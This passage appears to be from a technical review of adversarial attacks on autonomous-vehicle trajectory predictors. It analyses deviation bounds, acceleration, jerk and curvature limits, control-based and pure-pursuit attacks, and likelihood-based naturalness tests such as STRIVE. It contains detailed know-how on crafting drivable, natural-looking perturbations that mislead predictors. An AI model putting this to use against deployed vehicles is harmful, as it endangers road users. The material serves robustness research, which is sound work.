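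In the control-based attack on ADE by Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, with limits on the observed path only, the combination produced weaker attacks than the same-moment distance. It might be expected to allow stronger ones, because it leaves the timing of all but the last position free. The largest deviation averaged 0.53 m with the combination and 0.84 m with the same-moment distance, and the ADE was 0.74 m and 1.03 m. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues explain that the combination penalises the last position more heavily, which also restrains the earlier positions because the car's motion connects them. In their formula, the same-moment penalty is an average over all twelve positions, but the combination adds the last position's penalty in full, which gives it twelve times the weight. The weaker attacks may therefore result from this weighting and not from the distance measure itself.

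An attack's actual deviation can be far below the bound. When Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues also limited the car's future path, the largest deviation in the same-moment version of this attack fell from 0.84 m to 0.15 m, a sixth of the bound. Comparing attacks therefore requires D_max as well as d_max.

### How much a tighter bound weakens the attack

Zhang and colleagues varied the deviation bound in attacks on single forecasts, using the Apolloscape dataset. The figures below are averages over their three predictors, and the last row gives the share of directional errors larger than half a lane width.

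| | Bound of 1 m | Bound of 0.2 m |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in ADE | 239% | 86% |
| Increase in FDE | 206% | 80% |
| Average sideways error | 2.49 m | 1.31 m |
| Average error along the road | 6.31 m | 1.40 m |
| Errors above 1.85 m | 53.6% | 27% |

When the allowed deviation was cut to a fifth, the attack still caused more than a third of the original increase in ADE. Small deviations have this much effect because predictors infer speed and direction from differences between positions. Suppose a simple predictor extrapolates the car's path at the speed implied by its last two positions. An attack moves the last position 0.2 m forward and the one before it 0.2 m back. This adds 0.4 m to the distance covered in half a second, so the car appears 0.8 m/s faster. The six positions in a three-second forecast are on average 1.75 s ahead, so the average error is 0.2 + 0.8 × 1.75 = 1.6 m. With a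 bound of 1 m, the error is five times as large, or 8 m. These rough figures are not far from the measured errors along the road, 1.40 m and 6.31 m.

The sideways error fell much less, by about half. This is probably because Zhang and colleagues also limit acceleration, and their Apolloscape limit is much lower sideways (1.9 m/s²) than along the road (9.9 m/s²). At 2 Hz, moving a single position sideways by more than about 0.24 m breaks the sideways limit. Raising the deviation bound from 0.2 m to 1 m therefore gives the attack less extra freedom sideways than along the road.

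How quickly the error grows with the deviation bound also depends on the predictor and the data. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues tested drivable attacks on Trajectron++ with bounds of 0.25, 0.5 and 1 m. Most of the increase in error came between 0.5 and 1 m on L-GAP, but was already present at 0.25 m on rounD.

### Holding the deception for three seconds

A single wrong forecast may pass before the AV reacts to it, so Zhang and colleagues also attacked all the forecasts made over three seconds. With a bound of 1 m on Apolloscape, this raised ADE by 142% and FDE by 127%, compared with 239% and 206% for a single forecast. The average error along the road was also smaller, at 1.55 m compared with 6.31 m.

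The longer attack is harder because the forecasts share their inputs. Six separate attacks could use 36 independently chosen positions, but here, as in the false lane change, one path of eleven positions has to mislead all six forecasts. In the simple example above, the last position in each window has to be too far forward and the one before it too far back. But the last position in one window is the second-to-last in the next, so half a second later the same position has to be too far back.

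The attack can avoid this conflict by moving the car gradually forward relative to its original path, but then the bound limits how long it can continue. With a 1 m bound, the deviation can change by at most 2 m, from 1 m behind to 1 m ahead. An attack on one forecast can use all 2 m in half a second and make the car appear 4 m/s faster. An attack on six forecasts has to spread the 2 m over six steps, or three seconds, which adds only 0.67 m/s. The simple predictor's average error then falls from 8 m to about 1.3 m. Real predictors use more than the last two positions, so an attack can exploit other patterns, but the calculation explains why an attack sustained over several forecasts tends to be weaker.

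The stricter attack of Cao and colleagues, which leaves the final state unaltered, can't be used on consecutive forecasts, because every state in the sequence is the final one in some window and so none could change.

### Small deviations and tracking error

An AV's tracker estimates the positions of other cars with some error. If that error is as large as the deviation bound, the altered path may be hard to distinguish from ordinary noise. The tests above bypass the tracker, so they don't show how much of a 0.2 m deviation would remain after a new measurement.

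Tan and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They moved each position in trajectories that had not been attacked by a small random amount, up to 2% of the average distance between successive positions. For a car at 10 m/s recorded at 2 Hz, that is at most 10 cm. The average forecast error of Trajectron++ on nuScenes rose from 0.45 m to 3.71 m, and that of GRIP++ on Apolloscape from 0.013 m to 0.413 m. The exact values are doubtful, since Li, Yan and colleagues report an average error of 1.66 m for GRIP++ on unaltered Apolloscape data. But the increases suggest that small random errors can disturb a forecast even without an attacker.

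The same noise did little to stop an attack. When Tan and colleagues added it to adversarial trajectories for GRIP++ on Apolloscape, the average distance between the forecast and the attacker's chosen path grew only from 0.14 m to 0.20 m. Noise alone did not reproduce the attack, since it left an average distance of 2.26 m. They suggest that the attack would also work despite small driving errors, such as those caused by wind or a slippery road.

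Larger tracking errors could change this result, and the type of error matters as much as its size. A constant error, such as placing a car 0.3 m too far left in every frame, cancels when the predictor calculates speed and direction, but errors that vary independently from frame to frame don't. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ along the road, the error in the difference between two positions has standard deviation √2 × σ. An attack within a bound of 0.2 m can change that difference by up to 0.4 m. The standard deviation of the error equals this maximum change when σ = 0.4 / √2 ≈ 0.28 m.

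If the frame-to-frame error is a few centimetres, a bound of 0.2 m leaves room for an attack that clearly exceeds the noise. If the error is close to 0.3 m, the predictor will regularly receive differences of the same size in normal traffic, and failures at this bound mainly show sensitivity to noise. A tracker's average position error doesn't distinguish these cases, because it combines constant offsets with frame-to-frame variation. Many trackers smooth their estimates over time, which reduces the variation but may also remove part of the attack.

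## What a real vehicle can drive: smoothness and dynamic feasibility

A deviation bound limits where a car may be at each moment, but not how it moves from one position to the next. A trajectory is dynamically feasible if a real vehicle could drive it, given how hard it can speed up, brake and turn. To check this, researchers calculate up to three quantities:

- Acceleration is the rate at which velocity changes, in m/s². Its longitudinal part acts along the direction of travel, when the car speeds up or brakes. Its lateral part acts sideways, when the car turns.
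- Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes, in m/s³. It is high when a driver suddenly stamps on the brake.
- Curvature is the change in heading (in radians) per metre travelled. It equals 1/R, where R is the radius of the turn, so a circle with a radius of 5 m has a curvature of 0.2 per metre.

A trajectory's acceleration and curvature determine whether a car can follow it. Smoothness also requires both to change gradually. If a car switches between throttle and brake several times a second, its trajectory isn't smooth, even if the car never accelerates hard.

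### From positions to acceleration

Many driving datasets contain positions but no accelerations, so researchers calculate them from differences. Let x(t) be the car's coordinate along one axis at time step t, and Δt the time between steps. Then

- velocity: v(t) = [x(t+1) − x(t)] / Δt
- acceleration: a(t) = [x(t+1) − 2x(t) + x(t−1)] / Δt²
- jerk: j(t) = [x(t+2) − 3x(t+1) + 3x(t) − x(t−1)] / Δt³

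The heading θ(t) is the direction from one position to the next. The curvature is κ(t) = [θ(t+1) − θ(t)] / (v(t)Δt), where v is now the speed along the path and v(t)Δt is the distance travelled in one step. A car that follows a path of curvature κ at speed v has a lateral acceleration of v²κ.

Calculating velocity requires two positions, acceleration three and jerk four. The four positions in a nuScenes history window therefore give three velocities, two accelerations and one jerk value.

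The time step has a large effect because the formula for acceleration divides by its square and the formula for jerk divides by its cube. At 10 Hz, the car whose positions alternate 0.1 m to the left and right of a straight line has the impossible acceleration of 40 m/s² calculated earlier. At 2 Hz, the same zigzag implies only 0.4 / 0.5² = 1.6 m/s², which any road car can achieve. Its jerk falls even more, from 800 m/s³ at 10 Hz to 6.4 m/s³ at 2 Hz. The deviation is 0.1 m in both cases, so a trajectory close to the original is not necessarily feasible. In general, a zigzag with deviation d implies an acceleration of 4d/Δt², so at 10 Hz a deviation of only 2.5 cm implies 10 m/s².

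### What the sampling rate hides

The calculated acceleration can be low even if the car didn't drive gently, because the formula averages over the time between samples. If a car passes through the 2 Hz zigzag positions along a smooth sine curve, its lateral acceleration peaks at (2π)² × 0.1 = 3.9 m/s², more than twice the calculated 1.6 m/s².

Braking can disappear in the same way. Suppose a car travelling at 10 m/s brakes at 6 m/s² for a quarter of a second and then accelerates at 6 m/s² for another quarter, all between two samples at 2 Hz. It covers 4.625 m in that half second instead of 5 m. The calculated speeds are 10, 9.25 and 10 m/s, and the calculated accelerations are −1.5 and +1.5 m/s², a quarter of the true values.

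A higher sampling rate reveals such movements but also amplifies measurement noise. If each position has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in the calculated acceleration has standard deviation √6 × σ/Δt². For σ = 2 cm, this is 0.2 m/s² at 2 Hz and 4.9 m/s² at 10 Hz. A strict acceleration check at 10 Hz would therefore reject many ordinary cars unless the AV first smoothed their positions.

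Errors that build up gradually have a much smaller effect. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues calculate how much random acceleration shifts a car's last position by a typical distance σ over H steps:

σ_a = √3 × σ / (√(H³) × Δt²)

For σ = 0.25 m and the twelve positions of an L-GAP window at 10 Hz, σ_a is about 1.0 m/s². Independent errors of 0.25 m in each position would imply accelerations of about 61 m/s². A car can therefore drift 25 cm from its original path under gentle driving, but its offset from that path can't jump by 25 cm from one step to the next.

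### Limits from recorded driving

How much acceleration should count as possible? Zhang and colleagues took their limits from the datasets themselves. For each dataset, they calculated the mean and standard deviation of speed, of longitudinal and lateral acceleration, and of the rates at which these accelerations change. An altered trajectory had to stay within three standard deviations of each mean. Zhang and colleagues write that this range covers 99.9% of normally distributed data, though the correct figure is 99.7%. They also checked by hand that the limits were physically reasonable. The resulting limits, from Zhang and colleagues' supplement, are:

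| Limit | NGSIM | nuScenes | Apolloscape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (m/s) | 20.830 | 17.198 | 21.078 |
| Longitudinal acceleration (m/s²) | 1.455 | 2.550 | 9.914 |
| Lateral acceleration (m/s²) | 0.620 | 0.936 | 1.912 |
| Longitudinal jerk (m/s³) | 1.955 | 3.914 | 16.836 |
| Lateral jerk (m/s³) | 0.925 | 1.070 | 3.154 |

The longitudinal limit for Apolloscape is almost seven times that for NGSIM. At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car's stopping distance, v²/2a, is 77 m under the NGSIM limit and 11 m under the Apolloscape limit, so the NGSIM limit excludes much ordinary braking. If the Apolloscape limit also applies to acceleration, it lets a car reach 100 km/h from a standstill in 2.8 seconds, which only very fast cars can do.

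NGSIM covers highways, where traffic often moves steadily, so a smaller limit is unsurprising. But Apolloscape and nuScenes both cover city driving at 2 Hz, and their longitudinal limits differ almost fourfold. Measurement noise or different processing of the recordings probably explains part of the gap. If so, the limits partly reflect the sensors and software used to produce each dataset.

The jerk limits exclude some trajectories that the acceleration limits allow. At 2 Hz, the 0.1 m zigzag has a lateral acceleration of 1.6 m/s², which is within the Apolloscape limit of 1.912 m/s², but its lateral jerk of 6.4 m/s³ is about twice the limit of 3.154 m/s³. To satisfy both limits, the zigzag must shrink to about 0.05 m.

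Cao and colleagues object that dataset statistics are too coarse, because nuScenes contains accelerations above 20 m/s², while a top sports car reaches only about 10 m/s². Such values must be errors in the data. However, Zhang and colleagues did not use the dataset's maximum as their limit. Their three-standard-deviation limit for nuScenes is 2.55 m/s², about an eighth of the 20 m/s² maximum and well within what an ordinary car can do.

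Extreme values still affect the limit somewhat, because they increase the standard deviation. Suppose the genuine accelerations have a standard deviation of 0.8 m/s², which gives a limit of 2.4 m/s². If one value in a thousand is a false 20 m/s², the limit rises to about 3.1 m/s².

The objection applies more directly to Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, who use the lowest and highest accelerations in L-GAP as limits for their own attack. They acknowledge that L-GAP includes several collisions with unusually high accelerations, and suggest using a quantile instead to exclude the most extreme values. Their version of the dataset-bounded attack, which also took its limits from L-GAP, still produced paths with average accelerations above 36 m/s².

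Cao and colleagues' second criticism is that Zhang and colleagues limit lateral acceleration but not curvature, which a car's steering directly restricts. At 1 m/s, a lateral acceleration of 0.936 m/s² satisfies the nuScenes limit but corresponds to a curvature of 0.94 per metre, or a turning radius of about 1.1 m, which is too tight for ordinary cars. In Cao and colleagues' main tests, between 9% and 14% of the dataset-bounded trajectories exceeded their curvature limit.

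An unaltered trajectory can also fail a fixed limit if the recorded car brakes harder than the limit allows. Limits on the change from the recorded values avoid this problem, and Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues use them in addition to their fixed limits.

### Limits from tyres and steering

Physics offers limits that don't depend on a dataset. A car accelerates, brakes and turns through friction between its tyres and the road. If μ is the coefficient of friction and g = 9.8 m/s², then

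√(a_long² + a_lat²) ≤ μg

where a_long and a_lat are the longitudinal and lateral accelerations. With μ = 1, roughly the value for good tyres on dry asphalt, the total can't exceed 9.8 m/s². With μ = 0.5, a plausible value for a wet road, it can't exceed 4.9 m/s². Braking and turning share the same grip. On the dry road, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² has only √(9.8² − 8²) = 5.7 m/s² left for turning. Separate limits on the two accelerations, such as those in the table above, ignore this. Many cars can't use all the available grip to speed up, because their engines are too weak. Yin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SA-Attack*, put the maximum acceleration of an ordinary car at about 6 m/s².

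Steering limits the curvature of a vehicle's path. In a simple model, the curvature is κ = tan(φ)/L, where φ is the angle of the front wheels and L is the wheelbase, the distance between the front and rear axles. With a wheelbase of 2.7 m and the wheels turned by 28°, the curvature is about 0.2 per metre, or a turning radius of about 5 m.

The limits in later attacks come from *AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021), a program that alters the movements of other road users to make a complete driving system fail. Cao and colleagues adopted its values, and Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues for theirs. Along the way, two of the numbers changed their meaning:

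| Quantity | *AdvSim* | Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Acceleration | −2 to 2 m/s² | Within 2 m/s² of the recorded value, and within the extremes of the dataset |
| Curvature | −0.2 to 0.2 per metre | Within 0.05 per metre of the recorded value, and from −0.2 to 0.2 per metre |
| Rate of change of curvature | 0.05 | No separate limit |
| Lateral acceleration | −3 to 3 m/s² | No separate limit |

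*AdvSim* limits a vehicle's acceleration to 2 m/s². The later attack instead allows acceleration to differ from the recorded value by up to 2 m/s², so a car that was already braking at 4 m/s² may brake at up to 6 m/s² if the dataset contains braking that hard. Similarly, *AdvSim* uses 0.05 to limit how fast the curvature changes over time, while the later attack uses it to limit how far the curvature may differ from the recorded value.

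Without a separate limit on lateral acceleration, the permitted change in curvature may be too large at high speed. If a car on a straight road turns with a curvature of 0.05 per metre, its lateral acceleration is 5² × 0.05 = 1.25 m/s² at 5 m/s, but 11.25 m/s² at 15 m/s, which is more than the tyres can provide even on a dry road. *AdvSim*'s limit of 3 m/s² would reduce the permitted curvature at 15 m/s to 0.013 per metre. The problem is probably less serious in L-GAP, which consists of left turns at an intersection, where cars usually drive slowly.

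### Limits from standards

A vehicle may be able to make a movement that an AV's developer would not reasonably expect. IEEE 2846, a 2022 standard, defines a minimum set of assumptions that developers must consider about the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846 20220117* (2022), the assumptions concern kinematic properties such as speed and acceleration. They should make the AV safer without restricting its driving unnecessarily.

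Suitable values depend on the scenario, and IEEE recommended practice 3321-2024 (IEEE, 2024) describes how to choose them and update them as the scenario develops. The scope of the standard, as given in GlobalSpec's *Assumptions in Safety-Related Models* (2022), excludes uncertainty from prediction and perception errors, which are the errors that adversarial trajectories exploit.

UN Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping is more specific. Alms and colleagues illustrate its three scenarios in a paper for a conference on the traffic simulator SUMO: a car cuts in, a car moves out of the lane and exposes another one ahead, and the car ahead brakes. In the text that Lexploria reproduces, the duty to avoid a collision with a car that cuts in applies only under certain conditions, including that the car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. In that time, a predictor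 receives about seven positions at 10 Hz and one or two at 2 Hz.

These documents could help a researcher decide which manoeuvres an AV ought to handle, but they are less useful as limits on small alterations. A car that drifts 30 cm within its lane doesn't cut in or move out, and it may not brake. Zhang et al., Cao et al. and Schumann et al. all took their limits from datasets or vehicle models instead.

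### Altering the controls instead of the positions

A position-based attack has to check whether each altered trajectory is feasible. A control-based attack alters what a driver controls, and then calculates where the car would go. Cao and colleagues introduced this approach to attacks on predictors, using a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front and one rear wheel and ignores tyre slip. Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues adapted it to datasets that contain only positions. Their attack repeats four steps, although it needs the first only once:

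1. Recover the controls. The attack calculates the speed v(t) and heading θ(t) from successive positions, and from these the acceleration a(t) = [v(t+1) − v(t)] / Δt and the curvature κ(t) = [θ(t+1) − θ(t)] / (v(t)Δt).
2. Alter the controls. It adds a small change to each acceleration and curvature to give a′(t) = a(t) + δ_a(t) and κ′(t) = κ(t) + δ_κ(t). Here δ_a stays within ±2 m/s² and δ_κ within ±0.05 per metre, and a′ and κ′ also stay within the fixed limits described above.
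3. Recompute the trajectory. Starting from the original first position, speed and heading, it calculates each new state from the one before:
   - v(t+1) = v(t) + a′(t)Δt
   - θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t)κ′(t)Δt
   - x(t+1) = x(t) + v(t+1) cos θ(t+1) Δt
   - y(t+1) = y(t) + v(t+1) sin θ(t+1) Δt
4. Improve the alteration. It passes the new positions to the predictor, calculates how each δ_a and δ_κ affects the forecast error, and adjusts them. It does this 100 times.

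Because each state depends on the previous one, a single change affects every later position. Suppose a car drives straight at 10 m/s, and the attack adds a curvature of 0.05 per metre for one step of 0.1 seconds. The heading changes by 10 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.05 radians, or about 3°. The car then drifts 5 cm sideways each step until another change in curvature straightens it. The attack can't move one position on its own, so it can't produce the 40 m/s² zigzag.

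The first two positions give only one speed, so Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues assume that speed and heading stay constant over the first two time steps. If a car stops and rolls backwards, the direction from one position to the next changes by 180°, which would imply an impossible turn. The attack therefore treats any change of more than 90° as a switch between forward and reverse, and reverses the sign of the car's speed.

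Curvature is also unreliable at very low speeds, because the formula divides by the distance travelled. If a nearly stationary car moves 1 cm per step and noise turns its apparent heading by 45° (0.79 radians), the calculated curvature is 79 per metre. Such cases may have contributed to the results of Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues, who tested position-based attacks and found average curvatures of at least 20 per metre (a turning radius of 5 cm or less). The average accelerations, which don't involve this division, were also impossible.

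The control-based attack gave much more realistic values. When it targeted ADE without restricting the car's future, the average acceleration was 1.66 m/s², compared with 0.51 m/s² for the unaltered trajectories. The average curvature remained at 0.006 per metre, so in these left turns the attack seems to have worked mainly by changing the car's speed.

The limits in step 2 don't guarantee smoothness, however. They allow δ_a to jump from −2 to +2 m/s² in one step of 0.1 seconds, a jerk of 40 m/s³. This is more than twice the Apolloscape jerk limit, the loosest in Zhang and colleagues' table. A human driver could hardly move from brake to throttle that fast. The limits also allow curvature to jump by 0.1 per metre in one step, which would require a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m to turn its front wheels by about 15° in a tenth of a second. The averages don't show whether the attack produced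 such jumps, because a trajectory can have a low average acceleration and still change abruptly.

### How the limits interact

Since a control-based attack already restricts acceleration, a separate deviation bound may seem unnecessary. But small accelerations add up. A change of 2 m/s² held for the 1.1 seconds of an L-GAP window moves the car by

½ × 2 × 1.1² = 1.21 m

relative to its original path. The step-by-step equations give 1.32 m, because they apply each change in speed to the whole of the following step. Both values exceed the deviation bound of 0.9 m, so the bound still restricts the attack. The car reaches it after about 0.95 seconds and would then have to reduce its acceleration in advance to stay within it.

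The same acceleration would move the car 6.25 m over the 2.5 seconds of an Apolloscape window, so the deviation bound matters even more there. Over half a second, it would move the car only 0.25 m, and the acceleration limit would be stricter than the deviation bound.

How far a car can move sideways also depends on its speed. A curvature of 0.05 per metre held for 1.1 seconds moves it sideways by approximately ½ × v² × 0.05 × 1.1². At 3 m/s this is 0.27 m, so the curvature limit is stricter than the deviation bound. At 10 m/s it is 3 m, and the deviation bound is far stricter. The two limits are about equally strict at 5.5 m/s (20 km/h).

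Acceleration and curvature limits therefore exclude sudden movements, and the deviation bound excludes gradual ones that go too far. An attack at a high sampling rate needs both constraints, because at 10 Hz a deviation bound of 0.9 m alone would permit a zigzag with an acceleration of 360 m/s².

### Filling the gaps between samples

At 2 Hz, the positions are too far apart for the control-based method to recover the car's acceleration accurately, so Cao and colleagues reconstruct a denser trajectory before they attack it. They first add positions along straight lines between the recorded ones, which leaves sharp corners at the recorded positions that a car couldn't drive. They then calculate the accelerations and curvatures this trajectory implies, and adjust these controls over five optimisation steps. The adjustment minimises the mean squared distance between the dense trajectory and the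 recorded positions, plus a penalty for speeds, headings, accelerations and curvatures outside their permitted ranges.

The attack then alters the controls of the dense trajectory, and the predictor receives only the positions at the original rate. In the earlier example of a car that brakes and speeds up between two samples, a check on the dense trajectory would include the acceleration, most of which a check on the sparse positions would miss.

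Many dense trajectories pass through the same four positions, so the reconstruction can't show which one the recorded car followed. But an attacker needs only one drivable trajectory through the altered positions, and the reconstructed trajectory qualifies if its controls stay within realistic limits.

The published penalty may not keep reconstructed trajectories within their limits. For a quantity x with lower limit x_lb and upper limit x_ub, let r = (x − x_lb) / (x_ub − x_lb). The penalty is r − sigmoid(r) + 0.5, the same function that Cao and colleagues apply to deviations, which are never negative. Acceleration can be negative, however, and when x falls below its lower limit, r becomes negative and the penalty continues to fall. Taken literally, the formula discourages high values but rewards excessively low ones, such as extreme braking. The attack also has hard limits on acceleration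 and curvature, which would prevent this, but the description of the reconstruction includes none. The code may differ from the formula.

### A trajectory with continuous steering

A limit on curvature alone allows sudden changes in steering, which Yin and colleagues address with a two-step attack. They first shift the recorded positions by up to 1 m to raise the forecast error, starting from 20 random perturbations and ignoring feasibility. A car may be unable to drive the resulting reference path, so they then simulate a car that tries to follow it.

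The simulated car uses pure pursuit, a steering method that continually aims for a point further along the path. Yin and colleagues set the distance to this point, p, to what the car covers in two seconds at its average speed. If the point lies a distance s to one side of the car's current heading, the desired curvature is 2s/p². The car approaches this curvature at a limited rate. It moves in 0.2 m segments, each a clothoid, which is a curve whose curvature changes linearly along its length. A driver who turns the steering wheel at a steady rate at constant speed follows approximately such a curve.

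The formula explains why the method suits both slow and fast traffic. Since p = 2v, the lateral acceleration for the desired curvature is

v² × 2s / (2v)² = s/2

and the speed cancels out. A point 1 m to the side calls for 0.5 m/s² at any speed. Zhang and colleagues' fixed limits, by contrast, allow impossibly tight turns at low speed.

Yin and colleagues compared the maximum acceleration on each trajectory. It never exceeded 1.8 m/s² for their own attack, but it exceeded 6 m/s², their figure for an ordinary car, on about 10% of the dataset-bounded attack's trajectories. Those trajectories can't have satisfied Zhang and colleagues' nuScenes limits, which allow a total acceleration of about 2.7 m/s². They may come from Apolloscape, whose longitudinal limit is 9.914 m/s², or from differences in Yin and colleagues' reimplementation. The comparison confirms that loose dataset limits allow unrealistic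 trajectories, but doesn't show that the nuScenes limits do.

The maximum of 1.8 m/s² also depends on the sampling rate, if Yin and colleagues calculated it from the 2 Hz positions. But the simulated car steers gradually along a continuous path, so a large swerve between samples is unlikely.

### Does closeness keep a trajectory realistic?

Li, Yan and colleagues avoid fixed physical limits in DTP-Attack, arguing that such limits trap the search in poor solutions and that a trajectory will stay realistic if it stays close enough to the original. Their search starts from a random trajectory that already misleads the predictor. It then alternates between a random sideways step, which keeps the distance from the original about the same, and a step towards the original. It accepts a step only if the predictor still makes the desired error. The procedure does not favour a smooth trajectory over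 a jagged one at the same distance.

The zigzag calculation shows when the argument can work. Li, Yan and colleagues report average perturbations between 0.12 and 0.45 m, using nuScenes and Apolloscape at 2 Hz. If these figures were the deviations of a zigzag, they would imply the following accelerations:

| Deviation | At 2 Hz | At 10 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 m | 1.9 m/s² | 48 m/s² |
| 0.45 m | 7.2 m/s² | 180 m/s² |

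At 2 Hz, a car could easily follow the smaller deviation. The larger one exceeds Yin and colleagues' limit for an ordinary car, but is within the grip of good tyres on a dry road. At 10 Hz, a car could follow neither. The low sampling rate therefore contributes more to the apparent realism than closeness does. Most trajectories at these distances would need less acceleration than a zigzag, which is an extreme case. However, if the figures are squared errors, as their label suggests, the typical deviations are their square roots, 0.35 to 0.67 m, and the zigzag accelerations at 2 Hz rise to between 5.5 and 10.7 m/s².

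Li, Yan and colleagues checked some of their results against a vehicle model. In one test, the attack tried to make a car appear to change direction or speed by shifting its forecast at least 2 m sideways or 3 m along the road. An attack counted as successful only if it achieved this shift and met the physical constraints of the vehicle model from *SA-Attack*. Between 41% and 81% of attacks succeeded, depending on the predictor and dataset, with the lowest rate for Trajectron++ with a map.

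The perturbations of 0.12 to 0.45 m come from a different test, in which the attack's objective was to raise ADE or FDE. Li, Yan and colleagues report no vehicle check for that test. Their abstract still presents the success rates together with "perturbations below 0.45 m", as if both described the same trajectories.

The success rates may even count against the claim that closeness to the original trajectory is enough to make an attack drivable. Between 19% and 59% of attacks failed, and Li, Yan and colleagues don't say how many missed the required shift and how many broke the physical constraints. Once the search finds a starting trajectory that produces the shift, it accepts only steps that preserve the shift. So unless the search often failed to find a starting trajectory, many of the failed attacks were probably close to the original but impossible to drive. Separate counts for the two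 kinds of failure would show whether this is true, and repeating the test at 10 Hz would show how much the result depends on the sampling rate.

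## Normal driving and an unchanged manoeuvre

A car can stay within every limit on acceleration and curvature and still drive in a way that almost nobody drives. Swerving into the next lane of an empty road and immediately swerving back, for example, is feasible but not natural. At a lateral acceleration of 4 m/s², which tyres can provide even on a wet road, the car moves 3.7 m sideways in 1.9 seconds. Cao and colleagues show a similar case in which the dataset-bounded attack changed a car's straight trajectory into a swerve to the left. They also note that their own attack can produce drivable trajectories with large turning rates.

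Researchers have tested naturalness in four ways:

- Likelihood: how probable is the trajectory under a model of recorded traffic?
- Human judgement: do people who look at the trajectory find anything wrong with it?
- Traffic rules: does the vehicle obey the law, or at least avoid collisions?
- Effect on others: how much does the alteration change the vehicle's influence on nearby road users?

These tests can give different results for the same car. The lost driver obeys the rules but drives unusually, while a driver who matches the surrounding traffic at slightly over the speed limit breaks a rule.

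### Likelihood under recorded traffic

Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021) built the best-known likelihood test into STRIVE, the scenario generator they present in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*. STRIVE tests the AV's planner by changing the next six seconds of traffic so that a vehicle collides with the AV. It leaves the past unaltered, but the same measure of plausibility could also apply to an altered history window.

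STRIVE uses a learned traffic prior, a neural network trained on nuScenes to represent how vehicles usually continue. The network describes each vehicle's possible future by a list of 32 numbers, z. It calculates a normal distribution p(z | X, M) from the past motion X and the map M, with common continuations near the centre. A decoder then converts z into accelerations, and a bicycle model converts these into a trajectory. The search adjusts z to bring a vehicle closer to the AV and adds a penalty of −log p(z | X, M), which is large for unusual driving. The bicycle model produces every trajectory, so even a very improbable z gives a trajectory that obeys the model's equations of motion.

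Rempe and colleagues compared STRIVE with a simpler method that alters one vehicle's accelerations and uses no traffic prior. The figures below describe the attacking vehicle in 139 scenes where both methods caused a collision.

| | Without traffic prior | STRIVE |
|---|---|---|
| Average acceleration | 2.00 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Vehicle leaves the drivable area | 16.5% | 10.8% |
| Distance to the most similar recorded trajectory | 0.97 m | 0.72 m |
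| Negative log-likelihood of z | 962.9 | 323.4 |

STRIVE has an advantage in the last row because its search penalises the quantity measured there. Distance to the most similar recording is a more independent measure, and it shows a gap of only about a quarter. STRIVE's likelihood score of 323 also seems high, since the average would be about 45 if the 32 numbers were drawn at random from a standard normal distribution. The learned distribution may have a different scale, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests that STRIVE's attackers still drive very unusually.

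One reason is that Rempe and colleagues deliberately weakened the plausibility penalty for the vehicle most likely to hit the AV, even though that vehicle's plausibility matters most. The penalty's weight falls from 1 for a vehicle that poses no threat to 0.005 for the most likely attacker. They weakened it because the recordings contain no collisions and a strong penalty made collisions hard to generate.

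Cao and colleagues criticise the wrong-way driving and call it a fundamental limitation of generative methods, because almost all datasets contain only safe driving and so give a model no examples of realistic danger. The weakened penalty is a more specific cause, and the planners contributed too. Head-on collisions were the most frequent type, which Rempe and colleagues attribute to one planner merely replaying a recorded drive and the other being unable to change lanes. A stronger penalty would probably have removed much of the wrong-way driving, but also many of the collisions that STRIVE was meant to find. The objection therefore still has merit, because a model trained without examples of crashes has little basis for telling a common kind of crash from a bizarre one.

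A further weakness of a traffic prior is that it is itself a predictor. On nuScenes, the best of ten forecasts from STRIVE's prior has an ADE of 1.75 m, compared with 1.51 m for Trajectron++. If a search can find trajectories that mislead one predictor, it may also find trajectories that a traffic prior wrongly rates as normal.

In *Adversarial Attack on Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles with Generative Adversarial Networks*, Fan, Wang and Li (2024) train two networks against each other using recorded traffic. The generator produces adversarial trajectories, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish them from recorded ones, which pushes the generator towards realistic driving. A vehicle model then adjusts each generated trajectory so that a car can drive it. On three public datasets, their attack outperformed an earlier state-of-the-art one.

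A discriminator doesn't give a probability, however, and if it can't separate the two groups, another network still might. The vehicle model also changes the generated trajectory, so the discriminator may no longer classify the final version as realistic. Fan and colleagues' approach would be a more convincing test of naturalness if a new discriminator, trained on the final trajectories, also couldn't distinguish them from real ones.

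### Can a learned prior produce realistic danger?

*Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) still describes a trade-off between danger and realism, in which searching only for danger can produce unrealistic behaviour and strict realism can make the scenarios less challenging. Many recent generators use diffusion models, which start from random noise and refine it in steps into a traffic scene. At each step, the generator can steer the scene towards danger while the model, trained on recordings, keeps it close to ordinary traffic. *RiskFlow* (2026) replaces these steps with one to save computing time and avoid accumulated errors.

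Better generators alone don't resolve the objection about missing data. *End-to-end Conditional Diffusion for Realistic and Controllable Visual Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) acknowledges that data-driven methods suffer from a severe imbalance between normal and dangerous events, and treats methods based on traffic rules, accident statistics and expert knowledge as a complement to them. Accident statistics address the lack of data directly because they record which crashes happen and how often.

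Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) reply more directly in *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes*. Their generator, AdvScene, sets only the attacking vehicle's starting position, speed and heading. The same unaltered driving policy then controls this vehicle and the rest of the traffic. For example, a car might pull out of a side street at an awkward moment but drive in the usual way.

AdvScene learns from simulated outcomes and receives the highest reward when the AV causes a collision. A penalty keeps its choices close to those of a model trained on ordinary scenes. AdvScene also rejects a scene if the attacking vehicle starts or ends off the road, overlaps another vehicle at the start, or hits the AV within the first second. Across 12 combinations of AV and traffic policies, AdvScene substantially increased the rates of collisions caused by the AV and of events in which the AV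 came within three seconds of a collision.

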